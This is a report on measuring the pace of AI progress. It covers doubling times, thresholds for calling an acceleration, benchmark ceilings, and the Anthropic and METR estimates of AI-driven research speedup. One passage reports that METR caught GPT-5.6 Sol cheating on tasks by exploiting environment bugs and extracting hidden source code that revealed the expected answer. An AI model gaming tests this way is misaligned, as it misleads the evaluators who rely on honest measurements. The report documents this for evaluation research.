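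The ECI and the time horizon both show progress speeding up, but they differ on when and by how much. Epoch AI's piecewise linear fits show the rate of improvement increasing by 90% in April 2024 for the ECI and by 40% in October 2024 for the time horizon. Together, the two measures strongly support an acceleration in programming and mathematics during 2024, but they don't establish its size or that every kind of AI ability sped up.

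### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has repeatedly revised its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government published in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months.

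Plans based on these figures would differ greatly, because a horizon that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9-fold.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, released later, were well above both the 4.7-month trend and the older one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Two models released close together are not enough to tell which.

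The change from 8 to 4.7 months isn't a clean test of acceleration either, because the February estimate covers only the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024, and AISI had fewer models for its earlier estimates. To check that the February estimate didn't depend on a single model, AISI left out each one in turn and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that excludes the November estimate. It also fitted METR's time horizons at 80% success since late 2024 and got a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it.

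But leaving out models can't reveal a problem that affects the whole task set. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. They did so under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which AISI set partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The two models' horizons therefore have very uncertain upper bounds, and so does any new doubling time based on them.

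Later results suggest that progress is still rapid, but they don't provide a new doubling time to replace the 4.7-month figure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the test. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute sees no sign so far that the faster pace since April is about to slow.

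Success on one network shows that the newer models can do something GPT-5.6 Sol could not, but it doesn't show how many doublings ahead they are. To learn whether the trend changed in April 2026, AISI would need to test several models from before and after that date on longer tasks with reliable human times.

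## Setting thresholds for acceleration and deceleration

A threshold sets when to call a difference between two growth rates an acceleration or a deceleration. A statistical test measures how easily chance could explain that difference. With hundreds of accurate scores, a 3% rise in the growth rate could be statistically significant but too small to change anyone's plans. Chance could also explain even a doubled growth rate if there are only two noisy scores.

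Epoch AI's 90% interval for the slope ratio of the ECI was 1.3 to 3.1. That interval excludes 1, so it is evidence that the trend changed. But it includes ratios below 1.5, so someone who reserves "acceleration" for a growth rate at least 1.5 times as high can't be confident that this change qualifies.

### Why the limits should be reciprocals

A simple rule compares the recent doubling time with the doubling time in an earlier reference period:

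R = T(recent) / T(reference)

The analyst chooses a limit c greater than 1 and labels the trend "acceleration" if R is below 1/c and "deceleration" if R is above c. Values in between form a neutral band, where the analyst reports no change. With c = 1.5 and a reference doubling time of 137 days, the neutral band runs from 91 to 206 days.

Limits of 0.5 and 1.5 are biased towards finding deceleration, even though both are the same distance from 1. R falls to 0.5 only if the growth rate doubles, but reaches 1.5 if the growth rate drops by a third. Limits of 1/1.5 and 1.5 require the growth rate to change by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

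Reciprocal limits also give the same label for doubling times and growth rates, because a doubling time below 1/1.5 of the reference means a growth rate above 1.5 times the reference. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, switching from doubling times to growth rates reverses the bias, because a 50% rise in the growth rate then counts as acceleration but only a halving counts as deceleration.

The slope ratio works better in practice because it still gives the sensible label "deceleration" when the later score is no higher than the earlier one.

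### How often the rule gives a false alarm

Suppose the true doubling time is always 137 days and the latest two records are 110 days apart. Suppose also that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, which is smaller than METR's intervals imply, to allow for errors the two models share.

1. The true growth between the two records is 110/137 = 0.80 doublings.
2. The error in the measured growth has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 = 0.42 doublings, by the formula for two-point estimates.
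3. The label is "deceleration" if the measured growth is below 0.80/1.5 = 0.54 doublings. That is 0.63 standard deviations below the true value, which happens 26% of the time.
4. The label is "acceleration" if the measured growth is above 0.80 × 1.5 = 1.20 doublings. That is 0.95 standard deviations above the true value, which happens 17% of the time.

The rule therefore mislabels steady progress 44% of the time, even when the reference doubling time is known exactly. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, false decelerations would still occur 26% of the time, but false accelerations would occur only 3% of the time.

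Even the reciprocal limits produce more false decelerations than false accelerations, because the noise is symmetric in the growth rate and a fall of a third is a smaller change than a rise of a half. An analyst could equalise the two error rates by calling a deceleration only when the growth rate halves, but would then miss more real slowdowns.

The labels can be erratic when we apply the rule to METR's records. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the successive two-point estimates of the doubling time are 50, 137, 188 and 56 days. Compared with 137 days, the labels are acceleration, no change, no change and acceleration. If we include Gemini 3 Pro, the rule gives a deceleration when Google releases that model on 18 November 2025 and an acceleration when Anthropic releases Opus 4.5 six days later.

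### Fewer false alarms, more missed changes

The next table uses the same noise and reference but varies the rest of the rule. When there are more than two records, a fitted line gives the growth rate. The last two columns show how often the rule detects a real change if all the records come after the change.

| Records | Limit c | False alarms | Detects a doubled growth rate | Detects a halved growth rate |
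|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 110 days apart | 1.5 | 44% | 83% | 62% |
| Five, spread evenly over 110 days | 1.5 | 39% | 86% | 64% |
| Two, 110 days apart | 2 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Two, 220 days apart | 1.5 | 13% | 97% | 74% |
| Two, one year apart | 1.5 | 2% | over 99% | 85% |

The rule improves most when the records span a longer period. Adding three records within the same 110 days hardly helps, because the records are still too close together for real growth to stand out from the noise. Wider limits reduce false alarms, but the rule then misses half of the changes that are exactly as large as the limit.

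A longer span delays detection. Suppose the growth rate doubles and the analyst compares scores one year apart. For the first few months after the change, most of that year still reflects the old pace. The slope ratio reaches 1.5 on average only when half the year lies after the change, so the rule needs about six months to have an even chance of detecting the change. By then, with a new doubling time of 68.5 days, the horizon has grown more than sixfold.

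The probability that a label is correct also depends on how common real changes are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the growth rate has doubled and a 90% chance that it hasn't changed. With two records 110 days apart, the rule correctly reports an acceleration in 8.3% of cases and falsely reports one in 15.5%, so about 35% of the accelerations it reports are real.

### Checking after every release

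The false-alarm rates in the table are for a single check. If an analyst applies the 110-day rule to three new records in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 80%. Even a rule with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of giving at least one over twenty independent checks. When checks reuse much of the same data, their false alarms tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one rises more slowly, but it still approaches certainty with enough releases.

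One remedy is to make each check stricter. An analyst can keep the total risk below 5% over ten checks by allowing each one a risk of 0.5%. For two records a year apart, this raises the limit from 1.5 to about 1.7.

Another option is a persistence rule, which attaches a label only if successive checks give the same result. Requiring two successive 110-day gaps to agree in direction cuts false alarms from 44% to about 3%. The reduction is this large because neighbouring gaps share a score, so their errors are rarely in the same direction. But the rule takes 220 days instead of 110, and it detects a doubled growth rate only 66% of the time and a halved one 32% of the time.

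The second check has to depend on new data. If one exceptional model makes the recent line steep, refitting that line a month later with that model still included doesn't confirm an acceleration.

Analysts should set the limits, the reference period and the number of checks before they see the scores. They could do this for the ECI. According to Globaia, a site that charts AI data, the record reached 174 points in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2. The bent trend line that Epoch AI fitted to records through November 2025 would give about 170 points by then. The record is therefore about 4 points above the line, while records up to June were within 1.5 points of it.

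An analyst could decide now to call this an acceleration only if record scores over the following year rise by more than 23 points a year, which is 1.5 times the slope of that line. Starting the new line at Claude Fable 5.2 would keep the jump out of its slope. All the scores should come from the same edition of the index.

### When one error costs more than the other

A false alarm and a missed acceleration rarely cost the same. If a false alarm costs F and a missed change costs M, taking precautions has the lower expected cost when

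P(change) > F / (F + M)

If missing an acceleration is four times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile once the probability of an acceleration exceeds 20%. The 35% in the example above would justify them, even though the "acceleration" label would probably be wrong. A low threshold therefore makes sense for easy precautions, such as extra testing, and a higher one for public claims or measures that are hard to reverse.

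### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic has to make this kind of decision about its own models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable, includes its threshold of two years' progress in one year. A model also crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

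Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes acceleration caused by AI from acceleration caused by extra staff, better tools or more computing power. The company wants to detect only the first kind, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The company checks total acceleration to rule out such a loop, because if progress hasn't sped up at all, AI can't have sped it up much.

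That logic works only if the measurement is precise enough. If the slope ratio could easily be 1 or 2, finding no significant acceleration doesn't rule out a doubling of the slope. AI help could also offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving the total pace unchanged.

### How one model changed the slope ratio

Anthropic began tracking the slope ratio with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It uses its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Anthropic takes the models that raised the company's own record and compares the slope before and after a breakpoint.

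Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with it at Opus 4.6. The earlier slope is almost the same in both cases, so the ratio is higher at Opus 4.6 because the gain from Mythos Preview is spread over a shorter period.

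The later slope is essentially a two-point estimate when the breakpoint is at Opus 4.6, because only 61 days and one new model follow it. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the slope ratio would have been about 2.9 instead of 4.3. Every breakpoint that Anthropic tried counts as an acceleration if the threshold is 1.5, but only some do if it is 2.

The score was also uncertain. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. It calculated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Those samples overlap heavily, so their results vary only about half as much as results from independently chosen sets would. Unless Anthropic corrected for this, the error bars understate how much the choice of benchmarks affects the score.

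Anthropic checked for the problem of repeated looks by refitting the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. If the method would have raised an alarm for every past model, an alarm for the latest one is no evidence that it is special. Anthropic describes the old trend as steady enough that a meaningful departure would be detectable, but it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

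Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, was close to the earlier trend. In its system card, Anthropic fitted a line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 is 1 point above it, which is within the error bars.

Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't enter the frontier series. Its score suggests that whatever raised Mythos Preview's score had not yet raised those of Anthropic's other models. But nine days is far too short to show whether Mythos Preview would help Anthropic build better models later.

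### Four explanations for the jump

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations for the jump:

- Mythos Preview was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after falling behind other companies.
- Anthropic increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep repeating.
- AI had started to learn general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting its own errors, which would make further progress on such tasks faster.
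- AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to speed up progress.

He found the first two explanations most plausible. Converted to Epoch AI's public scale, Anthropic's scores put Mythos Preview at about 161 points, which was on the industry's trend. A jump for a company that started from behind can therefore be ordinary progress for the industry. In support of the second explanation, he noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large.

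Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend, which is a persistence rule set in advance. The next two records on the public ECI were both close to the bent trend line, so there is no sign there of a further industry-wide acceleration in spring 2026. Anthropic's own index has to be judged separately because, by Todd's best guess, it contains more coding and other long, multi-step tasks.

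### Why a steeper slope doesn't show its cause

All four explanations could produce the same slope, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that the steeper slope did not show a twofold acceleration caused by AI.

First, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check it. Second, Anthropic's staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research result by itself. Closer inspection showed that each contribution was real, but smaller than it first appeared or of a different kind.

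The third reason is timing. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in its successors. This is a good reason not to attribute the jump to Mythos Preview, but it also makes the slope ratio a late warning. By the time the records show a doubled pace, the models responsible may have been in use for months, which favours a limit below 2 for starting precautions.

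Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because they still need computing power to test their ideas. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

That calculation depends heavily on how progress responds to productivity. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a power ε. If it takes a 40-fold productivity gain to double the pace, ε is 0.19 and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. Todd uses a lower estimate of the productivity gain, 1.6-fold, but expects it to speed up progress by a factor of 1.2, which implies an ε of 0.39. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, and a sixfold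 gain would double the pace.

### METR's reviews and the later estimates

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys in its review of the company's February 2026 Risk Report. It thought the survey on Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

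METR's more fundamental objection was that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility the Risk Report's argument left out. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly because of evidence from after the model's release.

By August, the estimate was close to the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public Risk Report that month that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

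No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's interval for the AECI slope ratio, published in November, implies a standard error of about 16%, ten times the difference between the two. A fixed threshold is useful for decisions, but readers also need the estimate and its uncertainty to see how close the decision was.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration under way. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

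The published estimates kept rising in the autumn. Zvi cites a speedup of at least 1.5 in September's Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 in the later Haiku 5.5 card. METR's assessment of 5 November put the AECI slope ratio at 1.9. Infobae attributes the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to the unreleased models METR included, so the increase doesn't show that progress sped up between the two publications.

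The case for an acceleration was much stronger in November than in April. Globaia puts the slopes behind METR's ratio at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. The later slope now covers about a year instead of two months. It also includes three internal models that, according to The Indian Express, finished training between July and October 2026, so it doesn't depend on Mythos Preview alone.

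METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but considered factors of 1.3 or 3 plausible. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably contributed substantially in late 2025.

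These estimates don't settle whether AI alone has doubled the pace. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speedup, its contribution is a factor of about 2^0.8 = 1.7, or 1.8 if the 80% applies to the added pace. For AI alone to reach a factor of 2, the total speedup would have to be between 2.25 and 2.4. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above that.

Outsiders can't narrow that range much. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

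Globaia describes an argument from the newsletter *Scheme* that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. If the current pace holds, 2027 will see roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model predicts four to five years' worth. Both cases are labeled "acceleration" today, and only results from later AI models can show which one is right.

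## Why a benchmark ceiling looks like a slowdown

No model can solve more than 100% of a benchmark's tasks. As the best score approaches that limit, its doubling time has to lengthen, even if AI is improving as fast as ever. An analyst who keeps fitting exponentials to the score will then report a slowdown caused by the benchmark's ceiling.

### The growth rate near a ceiling

The usual model for a score that rises towards a ceiling L is the logistic curve

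y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the inflection point, when the score is halfway to the ceiling, and k sets how quickly the curve rises. The formula behind the ECI treats a benchmark score as a logistic function of capability, so if capability rises by the same amount every month, the score follows this logistic curve over time. In that case, k is the monthly rise in capability multiplied by the benchmark's steepness, so a constant k means capability is rising steadily.

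Differentiating the curve gives

dy/dt = L · k · exp(−k(t − t₀)) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))²

The first formula also tells us that exp(−k(t − t₀)) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))) equals 1 − y/L. Substituting this gives

dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

Dividing by y leaves the relative growth rate, k(1 − y/L). A quantity that grows at a relative rate r doubles in ln 2 / r, so the local doubling time is

T = ln 2 / (k(1 − y/L))

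When the score is very low, y/L is close to zero and the doubling time is ln 2 / k. Later it is longer by a factor of 1 / (1 − y/L):

| Score as a share of the ceiling | Doubling time as a multiple of its early value |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 33% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |

If a trend is labeled "deceleration" when its doubling time exceeds 1.5 times the early doubling time, the label applies once the score passes one third of the ceiling, even though the growth parameter k has not changed.

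The local doubling time describes how fast the score is growing at one moment and doesn't predict when the score will next double. At half the ceiling, the local doubling time is only twice its early value, but the score would have to reach the ceiling to double again, which would take infinitely long. Above the halfway point, no further doubling is possible.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark starts at 1%, the early doubling time is four months, and k stays constant for four years:

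| Time | Best score | Gain over the year (points) | Doubling time over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | | |
| 1 year | 7.5% | 6.5 | 4.1 months |
| 2 years | 39.3% | 31.8 | 5.0 months |
| 3 years | 83.8% | 44.5 | 11 months |
| 4 years | 97.6% | 13.8 | 54 months |

The third year has the largest gain in points, yet its doubling time is more than twice that of the second. A breakpoint test on a long enough series like this would correctly detect a bend where a single exponential stops fitting, but that bend wouldn't show that AI progress had slowed.

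A ceiling can also hide an acceleration. If k doubled when the score was at 80% of the ceiling, the doubling time would fall from 5 times its early value to 2.5 times, which would still look like a slowdown compared with the early years. k would have to increase fivefold to bring the doubling time back to its early value.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. These are some of the records on the way:

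| Month | Best score | Doubling time since the row above | Share unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | | 97.0% |
| July 2025 | 16.0% | 0.8 months | 84.0% |
| November 2025 | 45.1% | 2.7 months | 54.9% |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 3.3 months | 15.4% |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 39 months | 7.5% |

From May 2025 to February 2026, the score doubled 4.8 times, or about once every eight weeks. From February to July 2026, it grew by 0.13 doublings, which gives a doubling time of more than three years. Taken literally, these figures mean that progress became about twenty times slower.

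Most of that was unavoidable, because even a perfect score in July would have given a doubling time of 21 months since February, more than six times the earlier 3.3 months. If some model reaches 100% in December 2026, the doubling time since July will be 44 months, so finishing the benchmark will look like a further slowdown.

The share of puzzles that the best system failed to solve halved in those five months, from 15.4% to 7.5%. That is substantial progress, though probably slower than before, since the same share had fallen by a factor of 3.6 in the three months up to February. A logistic curve through the November and February scores would have reached 99% by July. Perhaps the last few puzzles are unusually hard for AI. Either way, the evidence for a real slowdown on this benchmark is much weaker than a twentyfold change suggests. The ECI record also stayed close to its trend between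 February and June.

The ARC-AGI-2 records also come from different kinds of systems. xAI's Grok 4, a reasoning model, set the July 2025 record at about $2 per puzzle. Two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which uses much more computation on each problem, set the November record at about $77 per puzzle and the February record at about $14.

The doubling time changes if the series includes only results below a price limit. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31.1% of the puzzles in November 2025 for about 80 cents each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% in February 2026 for just under a dollar each. That is a doubling time of 2.3 months, compared with 3.3 months for the best score at any price. The ceiling again explains part of the difference, because the cheaper series started lower and had more room to double.

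### Ceilings below 100%

Faulty items can put the effective ceiling well below 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. Reviewers examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so the effective ceiling would be about 84% if no correct solution could pass their tests.

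When the best score is 75%, a ceiling of 100% implies a doubling time 4 times its early value, while a ceiling of 84% implies nearly 10 times. An analyst who corrects for a 100% ceiling when the true ceiling is 84% will therefore still find a slowdown that never happened.

Scores can still exceed the effective ceiling. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, and a model that has memorized the official fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) uses the audit as an example of a plateau that is caused by the evaluation and provides little evidence about the models' limits.

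In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some errors make a problem impossible to get right and others are harmless, so the old ceiling may have been higher than 58%. The correction moved the ceiling partway through the series, so old and new scores are comparable only if the earlier models are also tested on the new version.

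Small benchmarks are especially sensitive to errors in the answer key. The hardest tier of FrontierMath started with 50 problems, and the corrected version has 43. Each problem is worth 2.3 points, so one wrong answer in the key would hold a perfect model below 98%.

### Floors hide early progress

On a multiple-choice test, guessing has the opposite effect early on. Suppose every question has four options and a model knows the answer to a share p of them and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

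y = 25% + 75% × p

If p starts at 1% and doubles every six months, the score grows like this:

| Share known | Expected score | Doubling time of the score since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.8% | |
| 2% | 26.5% | 12 years |
| 4% | 28% | 6.3 years |
| 8% | 31% | 3.4 years |
| 16% | 37% | 2.0 years |
| 32% | 49% | 15 months |
| 64% | 73% | 10 months |

Knowledge grows steadily, but the doubling time of the score falls from twelve years to ten months, which gives a false appearance of acceleration. In practice nobody would notice the first two doublings, because the standard error of a score near 25% on a 200-question test is about three percentage points.

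When a benchmark has both a floor and a ceiling, steady progress looks like an acceleration followed by a slowdown. If p follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the relative growth rate of the four-option score peaks at a third of k, when the score reaches 50%. The measured doubling time is therefore always at least three times the early doubling time of p.

ARC-AGI-2 has almost no floor of this kind, because the solver has to produce a whole grid and a random grid is almost never right. Its low early scores are still a poor guide to the pace of progress. If most items in a benchmark have similar difficulty, models fail nearly all of them for a long time and then solve many of them within a few months. The jump in scores from 3% to 16% between May and July 2025 may partly reflect this.

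### When a benchmark stops separating models

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the same problem item by item. In their model, an item with difficulty θ contributes

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

to a benchmark's power to tell leading models apart. The capability of those models is c, and the function φ is largest when difficulty and capability match. The term z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the item has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. An item that every leading model solves tells us nothing about which is better, and neither does one that they all fail. As c rises, more and more of the useful information comes from the few hardest items. The formula is a theoretical argument, and Esposito and Zhang assume the shape of φ without estimating it from scores.

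Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how many benchmarks have reached this point. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, and stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling. The distinction matters because a real halt in progress would produce stagnation.

Their saturation index compares the top score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

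S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means the top five are too close to separate. Of the 60 language benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high or very high saturation.

That number depends a good deal on how they calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a benchmark of 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. The index is 0.84, or highly saturated, when the square root is used and the 400 questions count as 20, but only 0.03 when all 400 count. Akhtar and colleagues report that switching between the two methods keeps only 18% of their benchmarks in the same saturation category, out of five, although the ranking of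 the benchmarks is much the same.

The index also can't separate saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models that all score about 30% can also get a high index. They acknowledge that the two are hard to distinguish in practice. Someone estimating a doubling time can treat a high index as a warning that differences between the latest records are mostly noise, but can't use it to tell whether a plateau comes from the benchmark's ceiling or from a slowdown in AI progress.

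Benchmark age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to conclude much. More questions make small differences between models easier to detect, but they don't prevent the doubling time from lengthening, because the factor 1 / (1 − y/L) doesn't depend on the number of questions.

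### How METR ran out of long tasks

A time horizon has no ceiling, but METR can only measure it with the tasks it has. METR noted in March 2026 that no task in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite was over 30 hours long.

Saturation affects a horizon differently from a percentage score. The horizon is the task length at which a fitted success curve crosses 50%. Once a model solves more than half of even the longest tasks, the crossing lies beyond the data, and one extra success can move it a long way.

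Here is an invented example with two models. The weaker one solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 8 out of 20 eight-hour tasks. The stronger one solves 80% of eight-hour tasks and 14 out of 20 tasks that take a day of working time (24 hours). A logistic success curve through each model's two results gives these horizons:

| | One long task fewer | As measured | One long task more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 4.2 hours | 5.0 hours | 6.2 hours |
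| Stronger model | 58 hours | 135 hours | 1,600 hours |

One task changes the weaker model's horizon by about a fifth, but it can change the stronger model's more than tenfold. The stronger model's possible error is also much larger upwards than downwards. METR's estimates are steadier because it fits its curves to many more tasks, but they become unstable in the same way near the end of the suite. This instability also worsens the bias towards lucky records.

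METR reported the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". An analyst who enters this lower bound as a measurement of 16 hours imposes an artificial ceiling on the data. Claude Opus 4.6, 61 days earlier, had a horizon of 12 hours, so a value of 16 hours would give a doubling time of 146 days. If the true horizon was 32 hours, the doubling time was 43 days.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure. METR (2026) evaluated it in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranges from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores these attempts.

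That range covers 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. It is wide enough to fit either a stall or a sharp speedup. If the true horizon is 11 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly behind Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. If it is 270 hours, the horizon doubled every five weeks between the two releases. The estimate also used no tasks near 270 hours, which is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite.

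### How modelling choices matter more at the edge

METR's March 2026 correction is a smaller example of the same instability. To fit a model's success curve, METR looked for the horizon h and slope β that made the observed results most probable. Its calculation also mistakenly subtracted a penalty of β², which favoured shallow curves. A shallower curve tends to cross 50% at a shorter task length for weak models and at a longer one for strong models. The penalty therefore lowered early horizons and raised recent ones, which made growth look slightly faster than it was.

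The correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 293, or by 0.13 doublings. That hardly affects a trend of more than six doublings since GPT-4, but it is a sizeable part of the growth between two consecutive records.

METR then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon with eleven other success curves. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and by a factor of 2 for the 80% horizon, because the 80% horizon depends more on the slope of the curve. The 80% estimates varied more even though that horizon is only about an hour for Opus 4.6, well within the suite's range of task lengths, where the shortage of long tasks should matter less.

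Errors in the human task times also have a larger effect near the benchmark's ceiling. METR studied them with SIMEX, a method that adds noise to the task times, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to what they would be with no noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With only the private tasks, it was 5 hours 20 minutes. The highest and lowest of these estimates, for one model with one set of results, differ by 1.2 doublings, or almost five months of progress.

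METR warns against relying on these exact figures. Doubling the noise sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%, so the extrapolation is very uncertain. It matters more for the trend that the noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. An error that inflates only the newest horizons makes the end of the trend line too steep, so near the limit of this suite, a false acceleration is as much a risk as a false slowdown.

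Some evidence suggests that the long horizons are real. When METR repeated the calculation with every task time above eight hours cut to eight, recent horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, and some were still above eight hours. The long horizons therefore don't depend on a few tasks whose times were greatly overestimated. ErnestScribbler found in his reanalysis that if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time would hardly change.

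### METR's later measurements

For its September 2026 review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks relevant to AI research. One was a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Five tasks can show whether a model is good at particular kinds of research work, but they can't extend a trend line of horizons.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added the longer tasks needed to measure the trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. So the curve appeared to flatten only because the horizon had gone beyond what the old tasks could measure.

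The change in the estimated doubling time from about four months to 3.6 does not show an acceleration, because the task set also changed, and a revision of the tasks has shifted METR's trend before. The same problem affects comparisons between individual models. If a working week is 40 hours, the doubling time from Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra is about 120 days with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and about 90 days with it at the noise-adjusted 7 hours 38 minutes. A fair comparison would require retesting Opus 4.6 on the new tasks.

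The November update also includes work that calls for judgement, where scores are near the floor. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models could get much better at this before METR's staff accept a design, but the success rate would stay at zero until then, and a doubling time can't be calculated from a rate of zero.

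## Correcting for a ceiling and fitting S-shaped curves

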